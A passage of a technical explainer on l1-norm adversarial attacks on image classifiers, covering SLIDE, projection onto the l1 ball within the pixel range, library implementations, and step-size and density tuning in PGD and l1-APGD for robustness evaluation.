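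Tramèr and Boneh found that a network adversarially trained with a fixed percentile overfitted to it and did not become robust to l1 perturbations in general. They instead drew q at random between 80% and 99.5% for each attack, which on CIFAR-10 selects from about 614 coordinates down to about 15. They also had to double the number of iterations from 10 to 20 to make the attack strong enough. The attack in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* similarly draws the number of coordinates at random from a set range at each step, then divides the step size equally among them. In the paper's experiments, this randomness reduced gradient masking.

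### Loss curves for SLIDE, one-coordinate PGD and Frank-Wolfe

Tramèr and Boneh compared SLIDE at several values of q to one-coordinate PGD and to a Frank-Wolfe attack that Kang and colleagues proposed in 2019. They ran the attacks on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for up to 1,000 steps and plotted how the cross-entropy loss changed. With a suitable q, SLIDE's denser updates reached a far higher loss than either of the other attacks.

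The comparison measures how well each attack raises the loss, which is the right test of a step direction but a less useful measure of robust accuracy. An undefended network is easy to fool, and raising the loss further once an image is misclassified doesn't help the attacker. Tramèr and Boneh's accuracy figures compare SLIDE with EAD, a stronger but slower attack. On all five of their CIFAR-10 networks, four of them adversarially trained, accuracy under the two attacks differed by no more than two percentage points. SLIDE's simple rule therefore loses little effectiveness on those networks, although these figures do not show how one-coordinate PGD would have done.

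Frank-Wolfe keeps δ inside the l1 ball without projection. At each iteration, the attacker finds the point of the ball that has the largest inner product with g. This point is always a corner, where one coordinate changes by the full budget. The attacker then moves δ part of the way towards that corner, and the new δ stays inside the ball because the ball is convex. The fraction of the distance moved shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t at iteration t.

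Tramèr and Boneh blame this shrinking step for the poor result. A shrinking step suits a problem with a single optimum, because later steps can still correct early mistakes. The loss of a deep network has many peaks, so large early steps followed by small ones are likely to leave the search near whichever peak the first few gradients pointed towards. They believe this explanation but did not test it. Sparsity could also be part of the cause, because every corner of the l1 ball involves just one coordinate, as does each step of the PGD variant that also did badly. Separating the two explanations would require a Frank-Wolfe attack with denser targets or a different step schedule.

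SLIDE began as a practical fix, but Croce and Hein later gave it some theoretical support by showing that the steepest l1 step is less sparse when the calculation includes the pixel range.

### Sparse steps and sparse perturbations

Even if each step changes 1% of the coordinates, the total perturbation can change many more, because the attack selects coordinates afresh at every iteration. If SLIDE picked 31 new coordinates each time, it could reach every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image within 100 iterations. In the curved example above, with one-coordinate steps of 0.1 and no limit on the budget, the first coordinate's slope falls until the attack starts selecting the second as well, and later the third. After nine steps, three coordinates have changed.

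In practice the sets overlap because gradients at neighbouring points are similar, and projection back onto the l1 ball sets many small changes to exactly zero. The finished perturbation may therefore be sparse, but the update density k alone does not determine how sparse. EAD produces sparse perturbations even though it takes dense gradient steps, because its threshold sets small changes to zero.

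Shirian and colleagues kept SLIDE's 99th percentile and l1 budget fixed but limited how far any single coordinate could move. They measured spread by the *effective support*, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals m when m coordinates change by the same amount and is smaller when a few changes dominate. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, a limit of 32 grey levels raised the median effective support by 46%, while the share of images fooled only fell from 90.8% to 88.6%. On an ImageNet network, a limit of 8 grey levels raised the support by 96%, and the share fooled fell from 86.3% to 83.4%.

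The runs with a limit also used a more exact projection than the runs without one, so the limit may not fully explain the wider spread. Whatever the cause, the finished perturbations differed in spread by up to a factor of two, even though the attack selected 1% of the coordinates at each step in both cases.

### The dense "l1 fast gradient" step

Some implementations of the fast gradient method instead compute the l1 step by analogy with the l2 step. They divide the gradient by its l1 norm and move by ε · g/‖g‖₁. In the example this gives ε · (0.52, −0.31, 0.10, 0.05, −0.02). This step has the correct l1 length, ε, but it points in the same direction as the l2 step and changes every coordinate with a nonzero slope.

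The predicted gain of this step is ε · ‖g‖₂²/‖g‖₁, or 0.36ε here, which is less than the 0.4ε of the two-coordinate split. The gap widens in high dimensions. For 3,072 slopes drawn from a bell curve, the dense step achieves only about a third of the one-coordinate gain, compared with three-quarters for the 31-coordinate split, because most of the dense step's l1 length goes to coordinates that add very little to the gain.

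Dividing the gradient by its norm gives the steepest step under l2 only because l2 is its own dual. Under l1 and l-infinity, it sets the step's length but leaves the direction unchanged, so the step is generally not the steepest. An attack that uses this dense step with an l1 budget is still valid, since the final perturbation can stay within the budget, but it tests an l2 search inside an l1 ball. If the attack fails, the network may be robust, or the step direction may have been poor.

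### How attack libraries implement l1 steps

"l1 attack" can refer to several different steps, and the meaning of the number that controls sparsity can vary. In rai_toolbox, a library from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the optimiser L1qNormedGradientOptim performs the middle part of SLIDE. It keeps the signs of the largest gradient entries, sets the rest to zero and rescales the result to a chosen l1 norm. In the documentation's example, with q = 0.30 and a norm of 1.8, the gradient (0, 1, 2) becomes (0, 0.9, 0.9).

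The optimiser discards a fraction q of the entries. Setting q to 0.30 keeps the top 70%, which means two entries when there are three. SLIDE's usual density on CIFAR-10, k = 0.01, requires q = 0.99. A user who mistook q for the density and entered 0.01 would change about 3,041 coordinates per step instead of 31. The mistake is easy to make. Tramèr and Boneh write that a step changes many coordinates when q is much larger than 1/d, but under their algorithm 1 − q must be much larger than 1/d.

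A second setting, dq, makes the optimiser draw the percentile at random between q − dq and q + dq, much like the random percentile in Tramèr and Boneh's training. The optimiser has no argument for an l1 budget, so the user has to enforce the budget separately. The library's other l1 optimiser, L1qFrankWolfe, takes a budget. It uses the signs of the top gradient entries to choose the point it moves towards, so that point can involve many coordinates, whereas ordinary Frank-Wolfe uses only one.

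The general PGD class in advertorch has an l1_sparsity argument, which is empty by default. The library also lists L1PGDAttack and SparseL1DescentAttack as separate attacks. L1PGDAttack may not take SLIDE's steps, even though its name matches the norm.

The foolbox documentation lists fast gradient and PGD attacks for l2 and l-infinity only. For l1, it lists EAD and two other attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation. An older version, described in foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, had an iterative l1 attack with settings for the budget, step size, number of iterations and random start, but not for the sparsity of each step. The list of cleverhans attacks that Papernot and colleagues gave in 2018 also had no sparse l1 step, and EAD was the only attack in it designed around l1.

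Versions of SLIDE differ in their starting point and loss. The printed algorithm starts from a zero perturbation and does not specify the loss. Shirian and colleagues ran a version based on the released design, which starts from random noise and maximises a margin between class scores.

To check an implementation, a user can run one update on a known gradient. With the five-coordinate example and a setting meant to select two coordinates, the step should be η · (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 0). A single nonzero entry suggests the one-coordinate step, and five unequal entries suggest the dense one. Two entries of full size η mean that the code doesn't divide by the number of selected coordinates, so the l1 length of its step grows with that number. Papernot and colleagues ask researchers to report the library version and the value of every setting with their results. For an l1 attack, that should include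 the sparsity value and whether it counts the coordinates that change or those that don't.

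## Returning to the allowed set: projection and the pixel range

Each PGD iteration ends by replacing the proposed perturbation u with the closest allowed one. This correction is simple and usually small under l-infinity and l2. Under l1, it determines which coordinates stay changed, and the common shortcut for handling the pixel range leaves part of the perturbation budget unused.

### Clipping, shrinking and thresholding

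Ignore the pixel range for now, and suppose a step has produced u = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1).

| Norm | Projection rule | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | cut any change larger than ε down to ε | 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) |
| l2 | multiply every change by ε/‖u‖₂ | 1 | (0.85, 0.47, 0.19, 0.09) |
| l1 | subtract one threshold λ from every magnitude, and set anything below zero to zero | 1 | (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) |

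All three projection rules apply only when u is over budget, and none changes the sign of a change. The l1 threshold here is 0.2, so the l1 projection sets the third change, whose size is exactly 0.2, and the smaller fourth change to zero. The l2 projection keeps all four changes nonzero.

The l1 rule produces zeros because cutting a change by t lowers the l1 norm by t, whether the change was large or small. Each cut also adds t² to the squared distance from u, so two cuts of 0.1 add 0.02, while a single cut of 0.2 adds 0.04. The closest allowed point therefore comes from cutting every coordinate by the same amount, except that small ones stop at zero. Under l2, cutting a large change lowers the norm more than cutting a small one by the same amount. The closest point then comes from cuts proportional to the changes, so no nonzero change reaches zero.

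An attacker could also meet the l1 budget by rescaling u to (0.53, 0.29, 0.12, 0.06), but that perturbation is 0.43 from u, while the thresholded one is 0.36 away. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) calls the thresholding rule soft-thresholding and applies it to the LASSO, a form of regression with an l1 limit on the coefficients.

A program can find λ by sorting the magnitudes and working out how many stay above the threshold. *Efficient Projection Algorithms onto the Weighted l1 Ball* (2020) gives the worst-case running time of this method as O(d log d), which grows slightly faster than the number of coordinates, d. SLIDE uses an earlier algorithm by Duchi and colleagues for the same projection.

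During an attack, the threshold shrinks old changes to make room for new ones. Suppose SLIDE has used its full l1 budget of 12 on 200 coordinates. It then increases the changes at 31 of them with a step of length 3.06, the value Croce and Hein use at this budget. The projection removes 3.06 again by taking about 0.015, or four grey levels, from each of the 200 coordinates. The 31 selected coordinates gained 25 grey levels each, so they still grow. The others shrink, and a change of 15 grey levels, the average here, disappears after about four iterations unless the gradient selects that coordinate again.

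The projection depends on the budget's norm, not on how the attacker chose the step. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* notes that attackers typically use the same norm for both. However, a dense l2 step followed by an l1 projection can also leave many coordinates of the perturbation at zero.

### Budget lost by clipping after an l1 projection

Now suppose the first coordinate of the image is 0.6, so it can rise by only 0.4, and the other three have enough room to change. The attacker has to satisfy both the l1 budget of 1 and the pixel range.

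| Method | Result | l1 norm | Distance from u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, then clip | (0.4, 0.3, 0, 0) | 0.7 | 0.58 |
| Clip, then project | (0.35, 0.45, 0.15, 0.05) | 1 | 0.56 |
| Exact projection | (0.4, 0.433, 0.133, 0.033) | 1 | 0.51 |

Projecting first shrinks the changes in the other coordinates to allow a change of 0.7 in the first one. Clipping then reduces that change to 0.4 without restoring the others, so 0.3 of the budget goes unused. The result also has only two changed coordinates instead of four, and this extra sparsity comes from the shortcut, not the l1 limit. Clipping first uses the whole budget, but it leaves the change in the first coordinate below its limit, even though the step was pushing that coordinate well past it.

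SLIDE and the attack in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, the two earlier l1 versions of PGD, both project and then clip. Croce and Hein prove that this never uses more of the budget than the exact projection. If u is over budget and the clipping removes anything, it uses strictly less, unless every coordinate that u changes lies beyond its pixel limit and the exact projection also uses less than the full budget. In that case, the two methods can use the same amount.

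Croce and Hein describe the shortcut as hiding part of the allowed set from the attack. The attack can still reach a hidden point if a step lands exactly on it, but a step that overshoots ends up short of it after clipping. These points matter because the best perturbation for a linear loss uses the whole budget and has coordinates at their pixel limits.

Croce and Hein measured how far short of the l1 budget clipped steps fall by simulating steps from random perturbations of random images. Each step was as long as the full budget, and they varied how many coordinates it changed. When a step changed fewer than 50 coordinates, clipping left the result far inside the l1 ball, while the exact projection stayed on its surface. With a budget of 12, a step that changes 31 coordinates moves each by 0.39, so many leave the pixel range, whereas a step that changes 614 moves each by only 0.02. SLIDE's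 steps are about a quarter as long as the simulated ones, so clipping probably shortens a single SLIDE step less than the simulation suggests.

### Computing the exact projection

Let rᵢ be the room that coordinate i has in the direction of uᵢ. It is 1 − xᵢ if uᵢ is positive and xᵢ if uᵢ is negative. In the notation used here, Croce and Hein's formula is

P(u)ᵢ = sign(uᵢ) · max(0, min(|uᵢ| − λ, rᵢ)).

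If clipping alone brings the l1 norm of u to ε or less, λ is 0. Otherwise, λ is the value that makes the magnitudes of the result add up to ε. This is the ordinary l1 rule with a cap on each coordinate, and the cap affects λ. In the example, the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.067 because the cap keeps the first coordinate below the value the ordinary rule would give it.

The derivation treats λ as a penalty per unit of magnitude. Each coordinate can then be solved separately by choosing the magnitude w between 0 and rᵢ that minimises ½(|uᵢ| − w)² + λw. The solution is |uᵢ| − λ, or the nearest limit if that value falls outside the range. Raising λ lowers the sum of the magnitudes, so the program has to find the λ at which the sum is exactly ε.

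Croce and Hein's paper states the problem as an arg max of the squared distance to u, which would select the farthest allowed point. It should be an arg min, and their solution is correct for the arg min.

The algorithm relies on the l1 norm of the perturbation falling in straight segments as λ rises. The steepness of each segment equals the number of coordinates that are shrinking, which can change at only two values of λ for each coordinate. At λ = |uᵢ| − rᵢ the coordinate leaves its pixel limit and starts to shrink, and at λ = |uᵢ| it reaches zero.

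1. Clip u to the pixel range and add up the magnitudes. If the total is at most ε, stop.
2. Sort the 2d values at which the slope can change.
3. Raise λ from 0 through the sorted values, updating the total and the number of shrinking coordinates.
4. When the total drops below ε, go back to the start of that segment and solve for λ.

In the example, the total at λ = 0 is 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2, and three coordinates are shrinking. At the next value, λ = 0.1, the total would be 0.9, which is too low. The three coordinates must therefore each shrink by a third of the 0.2 excess, so λ = 0.2/3.

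Sorting takes the most time, so the projection takes O(d log d) time, the same as for the l1 ball alone. For a CIFAR-10 image, the program sorts 6,144 numbers, which takes little time compared with a forward and backward pass through the network. The printed pseudocode starts from λ = 0 but sorts the values in decreasing order and updates the count to match that order. An upward search requires increasing order, as in the paper's proof, and the count must fall by one when a coordinate reaches zero.

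*Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) had already derived the form of the solution. Croce and Hein learned of it after their paper was accepted, and they point out that it did not give an algorithm for computing the solution or state how much computation this takes.

Shirian and colleagues find λ without sorting. They start with the interval from 0 to the largest magnitude in u and repeatedly halve it, keeping the half that contains λ. Twenty halvings narrow the interval to about a millionth of its original width. To limit the change in any single coordinate, they replace rᵢ by the smaller of rᵢ and the cap. They checked that their program's output met every limit and that a perturbation already within the limits came back unchanged. The four-coordinate example is another quick test, since a program that projects and then clips returns two zeros.

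### The pixel range under l2, l-infinity and l0 limits

Under l-infinity, the order of the operations makes no difference. The budget and the pixel range together allow each coordinate one interval,

max(−ε, −xᵢ) ≤ δᵢ ≤ min(ε, 1 − xᵢ),

and the closest allowed value is the nearest point of that interval. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that clipping to the two limits in either order gives this result. A coordinate at its pixel limit has no unused budget to pass on, because every coordinate has a separate allowance.

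Under l2 the coordinates share a budget, and Liang and colleagues show that neither order of shrinking and clipping gives the exact projection in general, although both always give an allowed perturbation. In the example with an l2 budget of 0.8, shrinking and then clipping gives (0.4, 0.38, 0.15, 0.08), with a norm of 0.58. Clipping first gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1), with a norm of 0.68. This is already within budget, so it is the exact projection. With a budget of 0.5, neither order is exact. Liang and colleagues found clipping first to be a much better approximation in practice. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that includes an adaptive version of PGD, clips first for l2.

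With the usual budgets, the error is small for l2 on photographs. If pixel values were spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that a coordinate lacked room for a given change would equal the size of that change. An l2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each coordinate by 0.009, so about 0.9% of coordinates would hit a limit. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, about 3% would, and clipping handles those coordinates exactly. With an l1 budget of 12 spread evenly over 31 coordinates, about 39% of those 31 would hit a limit.

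These shares depend on the images. In MNIST most pixels are exactly 0, so a step that darkens one of them has no effect at any budget. An l2 attack also changes coordinates with steep slopes more than average, so they are more likely to reach a limit of the pixel range.

A limit on the l0 count needs another rule. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* clips every coordinate first and then keeps those that bring the result closest to u. Suppose the attacker may change only one coordinate. The first has a proposed change of 0.9 but can change by only 0.1 before it reaches the edge of the pixel range. The second has a proposed change of 0.5 and room for all of it. The projection keeps the second, despite its smaller proposed change, because this lowers the squared distance to u by 0.25, while keeping the first would lower it by only 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17.

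No projection formula is available for most other measures of size, so ordinary PGD does not apply. Liang and colleagues handle these cases without projection, using a general solver that takes the budget and the pixel range as constraints.

### The steepest l1 step within the pixel range

A step that changes only one coordinate and stays within the pixel range would leave at least 11 of a budget of 12 unused. Croce and Hein therefore look for the perturbation δ that maximises g·δ within both the budget and the pixel range.

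The solution is to take the coordinates in decreasing order of |gᵢ| and move each one to its pixel limit, in the direction that raises the loss, until the budget runs out. The last coordinate gets whatever budget remains. This is optimal because shifting budget from a steeper coordinate to a less steep one lowers the predicted gain. The paper's printed proposition puts the smallest slopes first, but the proof uses the correct, decreasing order.

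The gradient in the previous section was (0.5, −0.3, 0.1, 0.05, −0.02). With a budget of 1 and an image whose first three coordinates are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the first coordinate can rise by 0.4 and the second can fall by 0.5, which leaves 0.1 of the budget for the third. The resulting step, (0.4, −0.5, 0.1, 0, 0), has a predicted gain of 0.36. Splitting the budget equally between the two steepest coordinates and clipping the first gives 0.35.

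The number of coordinates that change depends on how far those with the steepest gradients can move before reaching 0 or 1. Croce and Hein calculate the average number for images whose coordinates are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The distance to either limit is then also uniform, with a mean of one half, so a budget of ε is enough to change about 2ε coordinates.

The exact average is slightly higher because the last coordinate usually has more room than the remaining budget can fill. For uniform values and a budget of this size, the unused room averages about 1/3. The selected coordinates therefore have a total room of about ε + 1/3, and dividing by the average room per coordinate, 1/2, gives 2ε + 2/3. For ε = 12 this is 24.67, which matches the value Croce and Hein obtain from their exact sum of probabilities. They also prove a simple lower bound of 18.5 at this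 budget.

Real photographs do not have independent, uniform coordinates. If every coordinate were 0.5, the step would change exactly 24 of them. In an image made only of zeros and ones, each coordinate has either full room to move or none, and the step would change 12. If the coordinates with the steepest slopes were mostly bright ones that the step pushed upwards, it could change far more than 25.

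SLIDE's usual setting of 1% changes 31 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, close to the 25 given by the formula. The gap is much larger on ImageNet, where Croce and Hein use a budget of 60. The formula then gives about 121 coordinates, while SLIDE's 1% selects about 1,505. When they tuned SLIDE for ImageNet, they chose 0.1%, or about 151 coordinates, which is much closer to the formula.

The calculation also assumes that a single step uses the whole budget. At a budget of 12, SLIDE's step is only 3.06 long, and under the same assumptions the steepest step of that length would change about seven coordinates. SLIDE also moves its selected coordinates equally instead of taking each to its limit. The pixel range therefore explains why one coordinate is often too few, but the case for 31 coordinates rests mainly on curvature and the small number of iterations. Croce and Hein call the justification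 partial, and their attack, l1-APGD, starts with much denser steps and makes them sparser as it runs.

### The effect of exact projection on attack strength

Croce and Hein tested both kinds of projection in SLIDE, in the other earlier l1 attack and in two versions of l1-APGD. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 iterations and two robust networks, one trained against l1 attacks and the other against l2 attacks. The exact projection raised the loss and lowered robust accuracy in almost every case. It improved l1-APGD a lot and the two earlier attacks only slightly. The improvement was clearest on the network trained against l2 attacks.

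SLIDE may have gained so little because its steps are short. When clipping leaves part of the budget unused, a short next step can use it, and SLIDE ignores blocked coordinates, so that step changes other ones. In the four-coordinate example, clipping left 30% of the budget, enough for a whole SLIDE step of 25.5%, so the loss is partly temporary. l1-APGD starts with steps as long as the entire budget, so it overshoots much further and depends more on the projection.

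The choice of projection also matters for attacks that do not use gradients. Square Attack is a random search that changes square patches of the image and keeps a change if it helps the attack. Its l2 and l-infinity versions clip each candidate to the pixel range, but Croce and Hein found that clipping worked poorly under l1. They instead made each candidate three times larger and then applied the exact projection, which made the perturbations sparser and the attack more effective.

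Shirian and colleagues measured a much larger effect, but under a stricter limit than the pixel range. They attacked 4,750 CIFAR-10 images that an undefended network classified correctly, using an l1 budget of 4 and a cap of 16 grey levels on the change to each coordinate. In one condition they ran the attack without the cap and clipped the finished perturbation. In the other they enforced all the limits at every iteration.

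| Attack | Success when clipped at the end | Success when projected at every iteration |
|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| FMN, which seeks the smallest successful perturbation | 3.8% | 91.9% |

FMN probably loses more because it stops close to the decision boundary, where removing a small part of the perturbation can restore the correct label. The gaps of 45 and 88 percentage points show that many successful perturbations exist within the tighter limits, and that an attacker who trims a finished perturbation misses most of them with FMN and about half with l1-APGD. The gaps do not measure how much SLIDE's shortcut weakens the attack, because SLIDE clips to a looser limit and does so during the attack, when later steps can still compensate for the clipping.

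## Tuning: step size, update density and number of iterations

The attacker has to choose the length of each step, the number of steps and, under l1, the update density, which is the fraction of coordinates that each step changes. The projection needs no tuning because the budget and the pixel range fully determine it. Poor choices weaken the attack and make the network look more robust than it is. On most networks, the step size hardly matters under l2 and matters slightly under l-infinity. Under l1, a bad update density can raise a network's measured robust accuracy from 14% to 59%.

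### Settings for each norm

Every PGD attack needs a step size η, a number of iterations, a number of restarts and a loss function, and the l1 version also needs the update density k. A restart repeats the attack from a new random starting point, and an image counts as misclassified if any run succeeds. Zhong and Liu's attack, which limits the number of changed pixels, has two step sizes, one for the pixel values and one for the scores that decide which pixels the mask selects. Small changes in these scores rarely alter the selection, so the attack draws new random scores if the mask has stayed the same for three iterations without success.

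The step size and the number of iterations depend on each other. Starting from δ = 0, N steps of length η produce a perturbation of norm at most N·η, so 25 steps of length ε/100 reach at most a quarter of the allowed norm ε.

Beyond that minimum, extra iterations may add little. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 iterations at seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except at very small step sizes, which did not give better final results. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

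Restarts can help more. In their later l1 experiments, Croce and Hein ran SLIDE once for 100 iterations and then with ten restarts of the same length. Accuracy fell from 14.2% to 8.7% on a network trained against l-infinity attacks, but only from 66.6% to 65.9% on one trained against l1 attacks.

### Step size under l2 and l-infinity

In the 2020 paper, Croce and Hein also attacked dozens of published defences with three step sizes, using 100 iterations and five restarts each time. The table gives the robust accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under ordinary PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

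| Network | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and attacked under l2 | 68.64% | 68.60% | 68.55% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network, l-infinity | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% |
| An l-infinity defence that probably masks gradients | 59.16% | 58.24% | 51.29% |

On all five l2 networks for CIFAR-10, the three step sizes gave results within about 0.2 percentage points of each other, although the longest step was 20 times the shortest. Under l-infinity, the longest step usually weakened the attack by about one percentage point.

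The geometry of the projection probably explains this. An l-infinity step of 2ε moves every coordinate with a nonzero slope to +ε or −ε, wherever it was before, so the attack jumps between corners of the ball and cannot refine a perturbation gradually. Under l2, if a step of 2ε is perpendicular to a perturbation of length ε, the projected result keeps 45% of the old perturbation and adds 0.89ε in the new direction, so the attack does not lose all of its earlier progress.

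Those jumps help when the gradients are misleading. Croce and Hein liken PGD with a step of 2ε to an informed random search, and that step size beat shorter ones mainly on defences that seem to mask their gradients. If a very long step gives much lower accuracy than a moderate one, the defence may therefore be masking its gradients.

No step size can make up for an unsuitable loss function. One l-infinity defence kept 78.94% accuracy at every step size when the attack maximised cross-entropy, but only 40–42% when the attack maximised the highest wrong class score minus the correct one. The network's predictions were so confident that the cross-entropy gradient rounded to exactly zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, so the attack had no direction to follow. Dividing all the class scores by a large constant restores the gradient without changing any predicted label. Croce and Hein's loss function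 also avoids the problem, because it divides the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling the scores does not change the loss.

### Update density under l1

A SLIDE step divides a fixed l1 length η equally among k·d coordinates, so changing the density k without adjusting η changes both how many coordinates move and how far each one moves. For example, halving k doubles the size of each coordinate's movement.

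Croce and Hein tested five densities on 12 CIFAR-10 networks, with one run of 100 iterations and a budget of 12. The only step size they give for SLIDE on CIFAR-10 is 3.06. The second and third columns below are based on the assumption that they used it throughout. The accuracy figures come from one network trained against l-infinity attacks.

| Density k | Coordinates per step | Change in each | Robust accuracy | Networks on which this k was best |
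|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 | 1.02 | 34.0% | 1 |
| 0.003 | 9 | 0.34 | 23.6% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 31 | 0.10 | 14.2% | 8 |
| 0.03 | 92 | 0.03 | 17.0% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 307 | 0.01 | 59.4% | 0 |

At the lowest density, clipping to the pixel range removes much of the step. Three coordinates can change by at most 3 in total, and by about 1.5 on average if pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The attack can select at most about 300 coordinates in 100 iterations.

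The failure at k = 0.1 has a different cause, which an example with two coordinates can show. Suppose the budget is 1, the perturbation is (0.5, 0.5), and the loss is twice as steep along the first coordinate as along the second. The attacker should shift some of the budget to the first coordinate. A step of 0.2 divided equally between the two gives (0.6, 0.6), and the l1 projection then subtracts 0.1 from each, which restores (0.5, 0.5). A step of 0.2 on the first coordinate alone gives (0.7, 0.5), which the projection turns into (0.6, 0.4).

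Once the perturbation uses the whole budget, a step that enlarges every changed coordinate equally achieves nothing. At k = 0.1 each step changes 307 coordinates, so SLIDE can hardly concentrate the budget on fewer. A budget of 12 spread evenly over 307 coordinates changes each by only ten grey levels. Gradients vary between iterations, so the attack doesn't stall completely, but this limitation probably explains much of the poor result.

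Accuracy differed by 10 to 45 percentage points between the best and worst densities across the 12 networks. However, few users would choose a value as poor as 0.1 after a quick test, and the default of 0.01 did well. On the three networks where 0.03 was best, the default left accuracy only 1.5 to 2.2 points higher. This comparison also somewhat exaggerates the contrast with l2 and l-infinity, because the density varied by a factor of 100 and SLIDE had no restarts.

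The best density seems to depend on the network's training. The three networks on which 0.03 worked best had all been trained against l1 attacks, either alone or together with attacks in other norms. On a fourth such network, 0.01 worked best, but by less than one point. Training against sparse changes may reduce the largest components of the gradient, so that an attacker loses less by spreading the step over more components, though Croce and Hein did not test this.

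The network on which the attack worked best at a density of 0.001 has a defence that makes its output jump as the input changes. Its accuracy under attack rose steadily with density, from 28.2% at 0.001 to 45.4% at 0.1. Sparse steps move each coordinate they change much further, so they may cross the jumps that keep shorter moves from finding errors, much as steps of 2ε seem to do under l-infinity.

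A density tuned on one dataset may not suit another. For ImageNet, Croce and Hein lowered the density k to 0.001. If they also scaled the step size with the budget, as they did for CIFAR-10, each selected coordinate still moved by about 0.10, the same as with the CIFAR-10 default. The distance moved per coordinate may therefore be a better starting point for a new dataset than the density.

### The APGD schedule for l2 and l-infinity

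The 2020 paper introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size during the attack, so the user chooses only the number of iterations. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, which can cross the whole allowed set, and shortens them when progress slows.

It reviews the step size at checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In an attack of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

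- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

The first interval has 22 steps, and the attack halves the step size if fewer than 17 of them raise the loss. After each halving, the attack returns to the perturbation with the highest loss so far, because short steps explore only the area around their starting point. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16 grey levels and could shrink to a sixteenth of a grey level if the attack halved it at every checkpoint.

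APGD also uses momentum. Each update adds three-quarters of the new step to a quarter of the previous movement, then projects the result again. This keeps the long early steps from reversing direction too sharply.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, which used three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks trained against l-infinity attacks. The networks' average accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the best fixed version, which used momentum and a step of ε/4. A sensible fixed step is therefore almost as good on average, but the best step varied between networks, and APGD removes the need to search for it. On most of the networks where APGD lost, a step of 2ε worked best, so automatic tuning does not solve gradient masking.

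### The l1-APGD schedule

The l1 version has to adjust the density as well as the step size. Croce and Hein want many coordinates to change early, when the attack has to make fast progress, and few later, when it refines the best perturbation. At a budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, l1-APGD works as follows:

1. Start with k = 0.2 and η = ε. Each step then changes 614 coordinates by about five grey levels each.
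2. After every 4% of the iterations, count the coordinates that the best perturbation so far changes, and let the next steps change two-thirds as many.
3. If the new density is at least 95% of the previous one, divide the step size by 1.5, but never let it fall below ε/10.
4. Otherwise, reset the step size to ε and return to the best perturbation so far.

Suppose the best perturbation after four iterations changes 450 coordinates. The next steps then change 300 coordinates each, a density of about 0.098. Since this is below 95% of 0.2, the step size stays at 12 and each selected coordinate moves by 0.04. If the density later levels off, the step size reaches its minimum of 1.2 after six reductions, which take 24 iterations in a 100-iteration attack.

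A falling density means the attack has started to explore sparser perturbations, where long steps are useful again. A stable density suggests that the current steps are too long to improve the perturbation further. The two-coordinate example also supports lowering the density over time, because sparser steps can still move budget between coordinates after denser ones have stalled.

| Feature | APGD for l2 and l-infinity | l1-APGD |
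|---|---|---|
| First step size | 2ε | ε |
| Smallest step size | no fixed minimum | ε/10 |
| Reviews in 100 iterations | 8, at shrinking intervals | every 4 iterations |
| What the review measures | growth of the loss | number of coordinates in the best perturbation |
| Change of step size | halve, never increase | divide by 1.5, or reset to ε |
| Return to the best perturbation | after a reduction | after a reset |
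| Momentum | yes | none in the printed algorithm |

By the last iterations, l1-APGD's steps change about 2ε coordinates on average, or 24 at this budget. The schedule doesn't set this number, but it agrees with the estimate for the steepest l1 step within the pixel range. The exact number varies between networks. The paper calls k, the number of coordinates a step changes, the "sparsity" of the step, although a higher k means a denser step.

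Croce and Hein also describe a three-phase version that spends the first 30% of its iterations in an l1 ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% in one of radius 2ε, and the last 40% within the actual budget, ε. Before the second and third phases, it projects the current perturbation onto the smaller set. The strongest l1 perturbations probably lie on low-dimensional faces of the allowed set, and a search confined to that set may take many iterations to find them. In a larger ball the same perturbations are interior points, so the attack can approach them from any side. The three-phase version reached a higher loss and lower accuracy than the one-phase version on both networks tested.

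The schedule also adapts to short attacks. On these two networks, one-phase l1-APGD with 25 iterations beat SLIDE with 100. In the density experiment, three-phase l1-APGD beat the best of the five SLIDE densities on 11 of the 12 networks. The exception was the discontinuous network, whose accuracy was 41.4% under three-phase l1-APGD and 28.2% under SLIDE at k = 0.001.

Both schedules are "parameter-free" in the sense that the user doesn't have to tune them, but they contain constants, such as 0.75, 1.5 and 0.95, that Croce and Hein chose and then kept fixed. The l1-APGD schedule still needed an adjustment for a very different use, adversarial training with ten iterations, for which they lowered the initial density from 0.2 to 0.05.

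### Collapse in l1 adversarial training

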